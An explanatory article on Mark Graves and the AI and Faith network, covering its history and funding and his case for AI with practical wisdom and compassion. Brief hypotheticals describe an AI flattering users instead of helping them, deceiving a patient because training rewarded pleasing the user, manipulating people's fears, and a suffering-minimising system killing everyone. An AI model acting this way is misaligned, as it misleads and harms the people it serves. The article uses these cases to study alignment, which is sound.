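# Mark Graves's work as research director of AI and Faith

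## Mark Graves, AI and Faith and the research director's job

Mark Graves is a computer scientist with a degree in theology who directs research at AI and Faith, a nonprofit network in Seattle. Its members are technologists, clergy, academics and business people from several religions who want the people who build and use artificial intelligence to draw on religious ethics. Graves coordinates the network's research fellows, scholars who usually earn their living elsewhere, and writes much of what the research team publishes. He mainly proposes that developers aim for AI with practical wisdom, the ability to judge and do what is morally good in a particular, complex situation. He also works on compassionate AI, systems that recognise suffering and act to relieve it.

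### How AI and Faith began

The network started in the Seattle area around the end of 2017 as "Faith Perspectives on AI". Seven organisations formed it: the Muslim Association of Puget Sound, the synagogue Temple De Hirsch Sinai, two churches, the business school of Seattle Pacific University, the University of Washington's comparative religion programme and a technology group, TheoTech. They explained their reasons in AI and Faith's *Announcing the Formation of "Faith Perspectives on AI"*. Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM had recently created the Partnership on AI, a forum on the technology's effects on society. The founders could find only one religiously oriented organisation among its outside partners, an ethics centre at Santa Clara University.

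The founders were also answering the historian Yuval Harari, who had written in *Homo Deus* that scripture does not address AI and that most clergy do not understand the science. They replied that hundreds or even thousands of technology workers around Seattle are religious and could supply the technical knowledge. That answers the criticism about ignorance, but it is harder to show that old traditions can offer an engineer anything useful, which much of Graves's research tries to do.

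Accounts of who founded the network differ slightly. The first announcement lists Bruce Baker, David Brenner and Salah Dandan as contacts, but Greg Cootsona, the present executive director, names Brenner and Thomas Osborn as co-founders in *Looking Forward to 2026*. Brenner, a lawyer who spent 35 years on technology and insurance cases, appears on both lists and still chairs the board. AI and Faith filed its incorporation papers in Washington State on October 17, 2018, after about a year of organising.

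The network started with 30 "founding experts" and eight partner institutions, all in the Pacific Northwest, then began inviting people from the rest of the country. By August 2026 AI and Faith's *Our Experts* listed 223 people. Most of those with a religious specialism work on Christianity, Judaism, Islam or Buddhism, and the others include software engineers, lawyers, investors and game designers. AI and Faith's *About Us* divides them into research fellows, who study what religious thought can contribute to AI ethics; contributing fellows, who run the newsletter, events, networking and media tools; and advisors, who share their expertise and contacts and give talks.

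### Money and management

AI and Faith has had very little money for most of its existence. It received $7,170 in gifts in 2020. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced on the nonprofit data website Siviq, shows revenue of $82,955 and spending of $55,941. The organisation paid no salaries that year but spent $47,766 on independent contractors.

In April 2025 the M.J. Murdock Charitable Trust, which supports nonprofits in the Pacific Northwest, gave AI and Faith $360,000 to hire its first full-time executive director. The grant was more than four times the network's revenue for the previous year. The application took 18 months, and AI and Faith thanked Graves among the four people who worked on it. The grant runs for three years in shrinking instalments and would not cover the advertised salary of $135,000 to $150,000, which would total at least $405,000 over that period. The network therefore also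 needs individual donors, and late in 2025 Brenner (2025) asked them for $45,000 by the end of the year.

AI and Faith shares a second large grant, of almost $500,000, with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The grant comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and paid for study courses on AI for churches and mosques.

Greg Cootsona became executive director of AI and Faith on October 1, 2025, chosen from more than 60 applicants. He is a Presbyterian pastor who lectures in comparative religion at California State University, Chico. He had earlier directed or co-directed grants worth $4.6 million, with much of that work on science and Christian belief. *Greg Cootsona, MDiv '91, Brings Faith into the AI Conversation*, a profile by his old seminary, Princeton Theological Seminary, includes privacy, the care of young people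 who use AI and fair treatment of under-represented groups among his goals. For 2026, he planned to focus on courses for congregations, publications and podcasts, groups for each of five major religions, projects within single religions, and possibly a conference. These five priorities do not include research, but he meant them to add to the organization's existing work.

### Graves's route to the job

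Graves came to theology from computing. The University of San Francisco's *Mark Graves* page lists a first degree in mathematics and computer science from the University of Miami in 1985, a master's from Georgia Tech in 1988 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan in 1993. His dissertation covered machine learning, natural language processing (AI for human language) and knowledge representation (storing facts in a form that a program can reason with). In *#WhoWeAre Wednesday*, an early AI and Faith interview, he recalls first applying AI to genomics and molecular biology. When an "AI winter" followed, a period when interest in the field collapsed, he worked with databases and studied theology. The Graduate Theological Union and the Jesuit School of Theology in Berkeley awarded him a master's degree in 2005.

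Graves grew up in the Bible Belt, went to church and liked mathematics, but he told the Muhlenberg College podcast ReligionWise, in *Religion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that he kept these things "very separate". That changed during a research project at Fuller Seminary and Caltech, when he was using AI techniques to study care and compassion and realized he could use the same tools to understand theological texts. He went back to industry to update his AI skills, and later held a fellowship at the University of Notre Dame, where he worked on moral theology. He has also worked at Roam Analytics and Parexel AI Labs, where he applied AI to clinical and pharmaceutical data.

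Before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, Graves saw AI as a tool that theologians could use. The release changed his view, and he told the podcast that theology now "really needs to say something" to the people developing AI.

Graves joined AI and Faith in February 2022, according to the organization's *Mark Graves*. He was used to gathering 10 or 15 people for a working group, and AI and Faith had more than a hundred who already cared about the subject. He began as a volunteer, then worked part-time and ran grants, and his responsibilities grew. Early on he helped coordinate the research fellows and was a link to the Partnership on AI, which AI and Faith had joined.

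The 2024 tax filing lists Graves as an unpaid board director working 30 hours a week, more than any other board member. A year later, in AI and Faith's *Getting Up to Speed on AI&F's Strong 2025*, Brenner described him as the paid, part-time research director. The same review also lists him as a board member, the corporate secretary and the volunteer chief operating officer. These other roles must take time from directing research.

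Sources differ on his title. AI and Faith now calls him research director, but the Institute for Security and Technology's page *Mark Graves* and another AI and Faith profile list him as "Research Fellow and Director". He also sits on the board, so "Director" could refer to his research job or his board seat.

Graves is almost certainly still research director of AI and Faith. The network's list of experts still gave him that title in August 2026. The University of San Francisco, where he teaches, lists the post under "Prior Experience", but the biography at the top of the same page refers to his work at AI and Faith in the present tense. The "Prior Experience" list also includes his post at Fuller Seminary, which AI and Faith treats as current.

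### What the research team does

The programme has no laboratory or central research staff. Most of its output is independent academic work by the fellows, according to AI and Faith, and appears under their own names. Ali-Reza Bhojani, for example, teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham, and Marius Dorobantu teaches theology and AI at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The programme's reading list includes Peter Hershock's *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* and Noreen Herzfeld's *The Artifice of Intelligence*. Universities employ most of the authors, so such books should not be credited to AI and Faith's budget or to Graves's direction.

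Graves coordinates the group's research. In 2025 he led 18 research fellows, who presented their work at monthly meetings and drafted proposals for grants that would pay for deeper studies. The fellows also try to track research on religion and AI and connect the people doing it. Some advise religious and business leaders on adopting AI.

Graves describes part of the job as mentoring. Many technology workers do highly technical work all week and go to a place of worship at the weekend, but don't know how to connect the two. He told ReligionWise that it took him about 20 years to work that out, and that he would like to help others do it sooner.

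The team's rule is to explain to government policy leaders why religious literacy matters and what religious groups can contribute, but not to advocate particular policies. The joint project with the think tank comes close to advocacy. In *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology promised that the project would point congregations to public consultations and carry their views into policy discussions. The project can still keep to the rule, because encouraging people to comment is different from telling them what to say. But that depends on how even-handed the teaching material is, particularly as the funder has strong views about AI risk.

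The rule applies to the programme, not to its director's opinions. Graves argued on the podcast that regulation can speed technology up. His example was American health care, which is normally slow to adopt new technology. The Food and Drug Administration, he said, decided early to treat AI as a medical device, and companies then knew what they had to do to win approval. Graves worked in the industry, but he offered no measurements to support this judgement.

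### The editorials in *Theology and Science*

The team publishes together most regularly in a series of editorials in *Theology and Science*, a journal that belongs to one of AI and Faith's partners, the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences. The series began in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and had nine pieces by early 2026. Graves wrote five of them alone and two with colleagues. Others wrote the remaining two, one on the Quran and misinformation and one on AI in the Catholic tradition.

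| Year | Editorial | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *ChatGPT's Significance for Theology* | Graves |
| 2023 | *What Does It Mean to Consider AI a Person?* | Graves |
| 2023 | *Truth and Regret* | Bhojani and Schwarting |
| 2024 | *Compassionate AI and the Alignment Problem* | Graves and four others |
| 2024 | *Encountering Artificial Intelligence in the Catholic Tradition* | Slattery and Green |
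| 2024 | *Framing Theological Investigations of Near-Future AI* | Graves |
| 2025 | *A Middle Path for AI Ethics?* | Compson, Graves and two others |
| 2025 | *Moral Attention Is All You Need* | Graves |
| 2026 | *Generative AI and Theology* | Graves |

These pieces are short, mostly four to eight pages, and are better suited to raising questions than settling them. They also reach theologians far more readily than engineers. Graves has taken longer arguments to AI journals and conferences, including *AI and Ethics* and the 2024 conference on AI, Ethics and Society. AI and Faith is an interfaith network, but the series relies heavily on one Christian author, though the co-written editorials do bring in Muslim and Buddhist scholars.

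### Meetings and talks

The programme's public work in 2024 included a meeting in Washington on July 25 and 26, "Generating Wisdom: Artificial Intelligence and the Bible." A written recap and videos followed. The tax filing for that year lists the Museum of the Bible as AI and Faith's partner in work on generative AI and sacred scripture. It also lists a related project to evaluate generative AI tools that people use for reading religious texts and for spiritual formation.

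The second was the session "Compassionate AI Ethics for Sustainable Healthcare", on September 17 in New York, at the Science Summit held alongside the United Nations General Assembly. Five fellows organised it and gave the talks. AI and Faith's *Compassionate AI* lists Thomas Arnold, Bhojani, Jane Compson, Graves and Cyrus Olsen as the project's experts. Their subjects ranged from Islamic AI ethics and Buddhist ideas of compassion to machine learning models and knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as a web of linked items. The session, which produced a video, was an exchange of ideas among scholars, and its place on the summit's programme does not mean the United Nations endorsed it.

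That same year Graves, Arnold and Olsen gave three papers on AI, health care and compassion at the American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christians in the sciences.

Graves has kept up a steady run of talks since then:

- In September 2025 he spoke at the University of San Francisco. The announcement, University of San Francisco's *AI and Faith*, promised a talk on recognising the ethical side of AI, with health care as the most pressing case.
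- In November 2025 he presented at the American Academy of Religion in Boston, a conference of about 7,000 people. Most speakers on AI there spent their time on the technology and left little for theology, according to AI and Faith's *Highlights from the American Academy of Religion Conference*, which calls Graves's talk an exception. The praise comes from his own organisation.
- On April 24, 2026 he gave a 45-minute talk at Gonzaga University, *Mark Graves on the Ethics of Responsible AI* (2026), as part of an event on value and responsibility in AI technologies.

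### Alignment, AGI and virtue ethics

The term "alignment" recurs in these talks and papers. It means making AI systems act on the intentions and values people want them to. This is difficult partly because people disagree about values, and partly because a system may learn something other than what its developers intended.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Graves told ReligionWise that the hope of building it drives much of the industry. Company leaders believe that whoever builds it first wins, so they resist anything that might slow them down, including regulation. He understands the fear of falling behind but doesn't fully share it.

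Virtue ethics starts from good character rather than from rules or outcomes. Someone who follows it asks what an honest or compassionate person would do in a given situation, and expects the answer to depend on the details. In the West the approach goes back to Aristotle, who called practical wisdom the virtue that lets a person find that answer.

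## The argument for building AI with practical wisdom

Graves argues in "AI Practical Wisdom and Compassion" (*AI and Ethics*, 2026) that AI systems should have practical wisdom, or at least something that serves the same function. He also discusses it in *Teaching AI to Care*, an AI and Faith podcast episode about whether safe AI needs to be wiser rather than smarter.

### From fear of suffering to practical wisdom

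Graves begins with people's fears about AI and finds that most are fears of suffering. People who worry about losing a job, or about a war fought with autonomous weapons, fear that people will get hurt. If that is right, a safe system is largely one that avoids causing suffering and helps relieve it.

Developers now use guardrails and reward systems to make AI systems safe. Guardrails are rules and filters that block certain requests or answers, while reward systems score a model's behaviour during training and strengthen whatever scores well. Graves regards both as external control. Whoever writes the rules and chooses the rewards has to guess which situations will come up, and a system with millions of users will meet many that nobody predicted, where it needs its own judgment. Graves concludes that practical wisdom is a better goal for developers than AGI.

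Suffering does not obviously cover every fear about AI. Some people would object to a machine running their government even if it made everyone comfortable. Graves defines suffering as the distressing experience of an actual or threatened loss of some part of one's self, which could include losing a say in one's government. But broadening the definition in this way gives developers less guidance on what to prevent.

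The contrast between outside and inside is also too sharp. A filter sits outside the model, but training with rewards changes the model itself, including its general tendencies. Children, too, learn virtues partly through praise and correction. Graves's complaint is therefore stronger against rewarding the wrong things than against rewards in general.

Others have reached the step about judgment independently. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine cannot be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgments. Work on "artificial phronesis" also came before Graves's article. *Artificial consciousness* outlines a version in which a wise machine follows no single ethical theory but learns from experience to read a situation, improvise and correct itself. Some of these researchers study whether "inner speech", a robot's running commentary on its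 own task, helps it act wisely. In one of their experiments, a person and a robot set a dining table together in a nursing home.

A system that needs judgment could stop and ask a person instead of acting alone. In AI and Faith's *An Interview with Mark Graves on The Making of Moral AI*, Graves imagined an AI with "general moral common sense" that would monitor other AI systems, interacting with them millions of times a second, and consult a person when it met a dilemma.

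### Why the goal is both harder and simpler than AGI

Graves calls practical wisdom both a harder and a simpler goal than AGI. It is harder because it requires moral competence, which an AGI could lack entirely. But it requires less general knowledge. Just as a wise nurse doesn't need to know tax law, a wise machine would need to know only enough to understand the people and situations it deals with.

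What an AI needs before it can be wise depends on its job. An assistant that answers anyone's questions on any subject might need something close to general intelligence. The goal is clearly simpler for a system with a narrow role, such as one used in a single clinic.

The proposal also bears on both parts of the alignment problem. Outer alignment is about whether the goal developers set matches human values, and inner alignment is about whether the system acquires that goal in training. Suppose developers want a chatbot to comfort people and reward it when users say they feel better. Comfort may be the wrong goal for someone who needs to hear bad news, which is an outer alignment problem. The chatbot may also learn to flatter people instead of comforting them, which is an inner alignment problem.

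For Graves, the outer goal is practical wisdom, directed at relieving suffering. Virtue ethics also suits inner alignment, because a virtue is a settled disposition. A person who tells the truth only when someone is watching, for example, is not honest. Virtue ethics describes inner alignment well but provides no way to test for it, since a wise system and a skilled imitation could give the same answers.

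### The four components of moral deliberation

Graves divides moral deliberation into sensitivity, judgment, motivation and the regulation of emotion by reason. The list resembles a model of practical wisdom by Darnell, Kristjánsson and colleagues, which *Wisdom in the digital age* covers. In that model, practical wisdom is a "meta-virtue" that helps people rank and apply their other virtues.

The following illustration does not come from Graves. A woman looks after her elderly father. A hospital letter says that he has cancer, and she asks an AI assistant to rewrite it so that he won't find out. He has an appointment next week to choose a treatment.

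**Sensitivity** means noticing what matters morally. The daughter's request looks like an editing job, but a sensitive assistant would also notice her father's right to know, the appointment and her fear. Graves is fairly hopeful about this component. In an essay for the University of San Francisco, he wrote that ChatGPT had defined moral attention as thoroughly as he could have. He added that today's models already have a basic mechanism for attending to cues in words and images, and that the challenge is to add ethically relevant data and training. Exercising moral attention is much harder than defining it, though, especially when a request doesn't mention ethics, as the daughter's doesn't.

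**Judgment** means working out what to do when good things conflict. Honesty is a reason not to rewrite the letter, even if doing so may seem kind. The answer could depend on whether the father has ever said he would rather not hear bad news, so a wise assistant would probably ask. It might then offer to help the daughter tell him gently or ask the doctor to do it. In *Theological Foundations for Moral Artificial Intelligence*, Graves (2022) described a system that could predict the moral consequences of its actions and represent moral norms such as duties or virtues. He thought developers could plausibly build it with about as much effort as other major AI projects take. He was more cautious in the interview with AI and Faith, where he said the tools were not "quite there yet".

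**Motivation** turns a judgment into action. The assistant may conclude that it should not deceive the father and then deceive him anyway, because its training rewarded it for pleasing the user. Graves said in the same interview that people often fail to act on what they know but that computers do not: "We tell a computer something and it does it." That is true of a conventional program but describes a language model poorly, because a language model picks up its tendencies from training and may not follow a principle that it can recite perfectly. This gap between knowing and acting is close to what researchers mean by a failure of inner alignment.

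He was more guarded about motivation in *Emergent Models for Moral AI Spirituality* (2021), where he wrote that AI still lacked, among other things, the felt experience of striving, self-awareness and the social abilities that shared commitments need. His 2022 paper avoids the difficulty by not requiring the system's moral decisions to be motivated, but an artificial practical wisdom with all four components can't avoid it that way.

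**Regulation of emotion by reason** keeps feelings in proportion. The daughter is frightened, and her distress should make the assistant gentler but should not determine its answer. Graves accepts that AI may lack human empathy, but thinks developers can still build systems that behave compassionately. This component has a practical equivalent even in a system without feelings, because the system learned from people's writing and could copy the way they give in to someone who is upset.

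### Where the idea of the Good comes from

All four components need some idea of what is good. An assistant could notice every detail of the daughter's request and reason about it flawlessly, and still rank a quiet household above the truth. Graves took up this problem in "Apprehending AI Moral Purpose in Practical Wisdom", where he defines practical wisdom as aligning immediate goods with a community's interpretation of a more ultimate Good. The paper came out online in 2022, and the philosophy directory PhilPeople lists it under a 2024 journal issue.

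He divides the process into three parts. The proximate part is seeing what a situation makes possible, including morally. For example, the hospital letter can inform the father or mislead him. The mediating part brings in the system's commitments and its learned patterns for understanding social life, such as what a parent and a grown child owe each other. The distal part is the wider community's continuing discussion of what is good, which should guide both the system and its developers.

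Graves does not choose one ethical theory to settle that discussion, because he thinks an early choice could leave AI badly prepared for moral problems nobody has yet imagined. The drawback is that a developer who wants to know what the Good is gets a procedure instead of a direct answer.

The procedure comes from Josiah Royce, an American philosopher who died in 1916. In Royce's community of interpretation, one person interprets a second person to a third, as a nurse might explain a patient's wishes to a surgeon. By doing this repeatedly, members build a shared understanding that doesn't belong to any one of them. Royce also expected them to share lives, memories and hopes, and to forgive members who betray the cause and then repent.

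A close-knit group can still share a terrible cause. Royce addressed this with a principle he called "loyalty to loyalty", under which people may commit only to causes that leave others free to commit to their own, provided those causes respect the same principle. This rules out a movement to stamp out every rival faith. It does not settle which of two tolerant communities is right when they disagree about lying to a sick parent, and such disagreements are common among the religions that AI and Faith brings together.

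Graves uses Royce to explain what he calls "machine spirituality". He told AI and Faith that an AI would have spirituality when it could take part in the kind of community Royce described, sharing goals and interpretations with people and other AI systems. In his account, the AI would not need a soul. He imagined an AI as a member of an international criminal court or a charity's board. In 2021 he thought language-processing systems could already contribute interpretations to existing communities, but he called it debatable whether or when AI could become a full member of one.

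In the same paper, he concluded from the idea of loyalty to loyalty that if there is even a remote chance that AI could become moral, people must not prevent it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had warned that people who hand caring over to robots might become less caring themselves. Graves accepted the danger but added that building a care robot and preventing it from caring would also be unethical. His argument gives a lot of weight to a remote possibility. A developer might have good reasons to limit a machine's choices, such as the patient's safety.

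### Moral attention

Royce's community can supply a purpose, but someone still has to notice when that purpose is at stake. Graves calls this ability moral attention and draws his account of it from the French philosopher and mystic Simone Weil. For Weil, loving a neighbour meant being able to ask, "What are you going through?" Graves first applied the idea to people, proposing with the philosopher Emanuele Ratti in a 2021 article on health care data that data scientists cultivate moral attention. He later described it as looking through the technical details of a job to see who might suffer from them.

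In *Moral Attention Is All You Need* (2025), Graves suggests that work on moral attention could extend the attention used in AI models to the moral side of human life. The title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The two kinds of attention share a name and a roughly similar function, but little else. To compute attention, a transformer turns each piece of text into lists of numbers, multiplies the lists together to score how relevant every other piece is, and uses the scores to update its representation of the text. In *Morality in AI*, Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025) stress that this involves no awareness, but they cite Graves's editorial as one of a few early attempts to connect the two. They suggest making the connection through the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea of "loving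 attention", a patient and just way of looking at another person. To do this, they say, developers could change what they train a model to do, adjust its internal weights while it runs, or redesign the attention mechanism. They call their work exploratory, so it shows that other researchers find the idea worth pursuing but not that it works.

### Problems with the argument

Graves wants judgment to keep AI aligned, but a system with bad values would judge badly, so developers must align the judgment first. He admits that this is circular. AI and Faith's *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom* opens with Aristotle's version of the same problem, that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without moral virtue. Aristotle thought upbringing solved this for humans, because children pick up good habits before they understand the reasons for them, and judgment grows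 out of those habits.

Developers could try something similar by starting with firm rules and close supervision, then giving a system more freedom as it proves reliable. But then the guardrails and rewards that Graves criticises would be a necessary stage on the way to practical wisdom. Groff and Symons (2023) write that AI systems with full moral virtue would solve the alignment problem. They are probably right, but then building such a system is at least as hard as solving alignment by any other route.

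Another doubt is whether practical wisdom is a single thing. The philosopher Christian Miller is sceptical that one virtue can do everything philosophers expect of it. The psychologist Daniel Lapsley, whose criticisms also appear in *Wisdom in the digital age*, doubts that a single measure could capture it. He adds that a strong moral identity can have a dark side, and that thinking and feeling are too intertwined to set against each other. Those two points count against Graves's components of motivation and emotional regulation. Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin (2026), however, defend practical wisdom in *Practical wisdom in medicine* as one integrated virtue with several dimensions.

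Graves's proposal could still work even if Miller is right. Developers could train and test each ability separately, which may be easier than aiming at wisdom as a whole. But they could no longer be assured that a system with one ability would have the others. A system could be very good at noticing what frightens people but have no inclination to help them, which would make it very good at manipulating them.

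One objection is that a system designed only to minimise suffering might kill everyone who can suffer. Graves replies by adding flourishing to the goal, so that an empty world would be a failure, and by counting annihilation as a form of suffering.

The reply about annihilation is weak because Graves defines suffering as a distressing experience, and people who died instantly and without warning would experience nothing. The physician Eric Cassell's well-known definition has the same limit. In his wording, quoted in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, suffering occurs when a person perceives their own impending destruction. Graves could drop the requirement of experience, but then his definition would no longer describe what most people mean by suffering.

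Including flourishing in the goal is the better answer, because dead people cannot flourish, but it changes the argument. Graves began with suffering partly because people agree about it more easily than they agree about a good life, and adding flourishing brings back the harder disagreement.

Some people who prioritize suffering would also resist the objection. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* assumes that only suffering matters in itself, but argues that this still would not override everything else in practice, because things like autonomy and stable ecosystems help to reduce suffering. This argument may be enough to restrain a person with limited power, but it is less reassuring about a very powerful machine, which might not need anyone's cooperation.

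Virtue ethics protects Graves's position from this objection better than his definition of suffering does. Vinding, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, treats virtue as a safety net for cases where nobody can calculate the long-term consequences. A compassionate person would stop an act of torture without working out its effects over the next thousand years. By the same reasoning, a compassionate person would not kill the patients to end their pain, even if doing so reduced total suffering. Graves's system would avoid the objection as long as it was actually compassionate and not just minimising a quantity.

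Graves also claims that practical wisdom could surpass existing alignment methods. He supports this with philosophical argument, but it needs an experimental test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on rules and another for the four components, then compare what they do in dilemmas unlike any in their training. Ways of measuring the results are starting to appear. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the head of a philosophically led laboratory describes testing the moral competence of language models, with a first evaluation released in May 2025. Graves has said that studying morality doesn't make people more moral, and for the same reason a good score wouldn't show that a model acts morally.

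### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Graves's picture of alignment as control from outside fits some of what AI companies do, but two of the largest have moved towards explaining reasons to their models and relying on the models' judgment. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic described this change to its constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models. The new version replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. According to the forum post *Constitutional AI Alignment*, the hope is that a model that understands the reasons will behave better in situations unlike those in its training, which is much the same case that Graves makes for judgment.

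In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company organises its guidance around five values, including care, and explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. These similarities are not evidence that Graves influenced either company, and the ideas are much older than his article.

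Both companies limit that judgment more than Graves's argument suggests. OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and sets firm boundaries around it. Anthropic tells Claude that when its aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical aims, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This is a practical response to the circularity Graves admits, since people keep the ability to correct a system until they can check whether its judgment is good.

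Graves's principle of loyalty to loyalty might allow such an arrangement. He wrote in 2021 that developers should protect AI's capability to make moral commitments even if no system can use it for decades, and that AI must not have to reduce what people are able to do. Anthropic ties its priority on oversight to the present phase of AI development. A permanent ban on AI acting on its own moral judgment would be much harder to reconcile with his principle.

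## Compassion in AI systems, health care and spiritual care

Graves wants practical wisdom to aim at relieving suffering. In *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (2024), he and Jane Compson of the University of Washington Tacoma describe how AI might do this in health care. They start with health care because compassion already matters there and hospitals can measure results such as recovery and physical signs of stress.

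They had made a broader case with three colleagues in an editorial, which AI & Faith's *Compassionate AI and the Alignment Problem* summarises. They were concerned, among other things, that AI systems may build later AI systems and that human values could be lost in the process. They proposed compassion as a core value because the major religions already teach it. It is a virtuous act of charity in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, a divine quality in Islam, and part of the path to liberation in Buddhism. This is enough agreement to start an interfaith project, but the traditions understand compassion differently, and choosing a value does not show how to preserve it through many generations of machines.

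### Suffering and the five elements of compassion

Graves and Compson define suffering as a loss of part of one's self. This extends the medical understanding of pain, which refers to actual or threatened damage to the body, because they see the self as having material, social and spiritual sides. A man who recovers well from a stroke could still suffer, in a way no heart monitor would detect, because he can no longer sing in his choir.

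Graves and Compson take five elements of compassion from Strauss and colleagues' 2016 review of psychological research. The table shows what each element would require of a machine. Several entries are inferences because Graves and Compson give few engineering details.

| Element | What the machine would take in | What it would do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising suffering | Face, voice, posture, words and personal history | Tell suffering apart from other strong emotions | Enough context to know what the distress means |
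| Seeing that suffering is universal | The needs of everyone its actions affect | Avoid helping one person by hurting others | An agreed way to compare people's suffering |
| Feeling for the person | Signs of distress | Let the distress change its priorities | Feeling, or an agreed substitute for it |
| Tolerating that feeling | Continuing distress and its own response | Stay attentive without withdrawing | An inner discomfort to tolerate |
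| Acting to relieve suffering | The person's wishes and the available options | Help, or call someone who can | Reliable judgment about what will help |

Engineers have made the most progress on recognition. "Affective computing" systems already identify emotions from faces, voices and body language. Graves and Compson accept that recognising suffering would take much more work, but they say it would not obviously take more than earlier advances in language processing or self-driving cars, both of which took decades.

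The list also leaves out the effects of the response, and a machine could act with good intentions and still make things worse. Morrow, Zidaru and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence technologies and compassion in healthcare*, propose six elements, the last of which is attention to those effects. In their account, people and machines can share the elements. For example, a sensor might detect that a patient is in pain while a nurse decides what to do.

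*Phronetic Attention to Suffering and Health Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's November meeting, adds that such systems would need to model several dimensions of suffering and "health agency", roughly a patient's ability to act and make choices about their health. A single distress score could not distinguish a patient in pain from one whose doctors ignore her wishes. The paper proposes elderly care as the test case.

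### An illustration from dementia care

The following hypothetical example does not come from Graves and Compson. Ruth has dementia and lives in a care home. Several times each evening she asks the voice assistant in her room where her husband, Sam, is. Sam died six years ago.

An assistant that treated her question as a request for information would tell her that Sam is dead, and she might hear the news as if for the first time, several times a night. To recognise her suffering, the assistant would have to notice that her voice is rising and that she asks only after dark, when she may be frightened or lonely.

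Seeing suffering as universal means remembering the other people in the building. The assistant could call the night nurse every time Ruth asks, but the nurse has other residents to look after. The assistant could also imitate Sam's voice, which might soothe Ruth but horrify their daughter.

A human carer would probably feel sad with Ruth. The assistant may feel nothing, but her distress could still make it drop a scheduled reminder about her tablets and attend to her. People find such feelings hard to tolerate, and a tired carer might snap at the tenth question. A machine can answer the tenth as patiently as the first, perhaps because it has no feelings to tolerate.

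Finally, the assistant acts. It might tell Ruth that she seems to be missing Sam, ask how they met, and play a song they both liked. If she became more frightened, it would call the nurse. But if she asked directly whether Sam is dead, the assistant would need judgment as well as compassion to decide how to answer, along with some knowledge of what she wanted before she became ill.

### Whether a compassionate machine needs feelings

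The third and fourth elements cause the most trouble for the design. Graves and Compson set out two positions on them.

On the first, AI needs some equivalent of feeling. They cite Christov-Moore and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that AI must be fully empathetic to prevent sociopathic behaviour and may need at least a proxy for suffering. Such a machine would have to resonate with a person's distress and manage that response well enough to help.

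In the second view of compassion, motivation matters more than emotion. Some psychologists hold that how people feel about an event depends on whether it helps or hinders what they are trying to do. On this view, compassion is a motive with two parts, one that detects suffering and one that acts to relieve it. A machine could have both parts without feeling anything. Graves seems to favor this view in his essay for the University of San Francisco.

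Motivation and emotion may be harder to separate than this suggests. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie describes evolutionary accounts in which emotion supplies the motivation to help. But those accounts explain how animals came to care for one another, and a machine could acquire its goals through training instead.

The second position is easier to implement, and it avoids deliberately creating a machine that suffers. But Graves and Compson define human compassion as an emotional response, so a machine without feelings would have only part of what they describe.

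### What Buddhism contributes

People who say that AI can never really care often assume that humans have an inner essence that machines lack. Graves and Compson trace this assumption to Greek ideas of the soul, which Judaism, Christianity and Islam later interpreted. Buddhism rejects the idea of a fixed, independent self and holds that what people experience as a self is a temporary combination of five changing processes: the body, feelings of liking or disliking, perception, volition (which includes ideas and intentions) and consciousness.

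AI has made some progress on four of these. Robots have bodies, computer vision resembles perception, affective computing deals with feelings, and planning software covers part of volition. Graves and Compson say that AI still lacks the sense of being an experiencing subject, but they see nothing in Buddhist thought that rules out developing it.

This removes one reason to think compassionate AI is impossible, but it does not show that anyone can build it. The missing process is also the one that matters most to critics. People who say a robot doesn't really care usually mean that there is nobody there to do the caring, and they can make that objection without believing in a soul.

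Developers can also draw a more precise idea of compassion from Buddhism. Buddhists call pity the "near enemy" of compassion because the two look alike, but pity centres on the observer's own feelings. Cruelty is the "far enemy", or opposite. Compassion also needs equanimity, the steadiness to avoid being overwhelmed. If an assistant kept telling Ruth how sorry it was, its response would be closer to pity, even if it sounded kind.

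The Buddhist account is harder to reconcile with the definition of suffering as a loss of part of one's self. In Buddhism, people suffer partly because they treat changing things, such as a healthy body, as permanent parts of themselves. A system built on the definition alone might try to restore whatever a patient has lost, while a Buddhist carer might help the patient become less attached to it. Both approaches could be compassionate, and patients will differ over which they want. Graves and Compson want AI in health care to allow for such differences in values.

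### Objections to artificial empathy and robotic care

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2022 that a machine able to recognize emotions would make emotional manipulation easier, and that a machine simulating those emotions would be deceptive. They also feared that simulated empathy would undermine what people expect from real empathy. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, had a related worry about sociable robots for children and old people. She holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling", even though people readily form relationships with these machines.

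Graves and Compson reply that developers must account for people's dependence on authentic emotion, and that a compassionate system must evaluate the effects of its actions. They also cite Sharkey and Sharkey, who argue that robot companions can be beneficial without deceiving anyone. Some elderly patients in Japan prefer robots because they don't feel obliged to return the favour.

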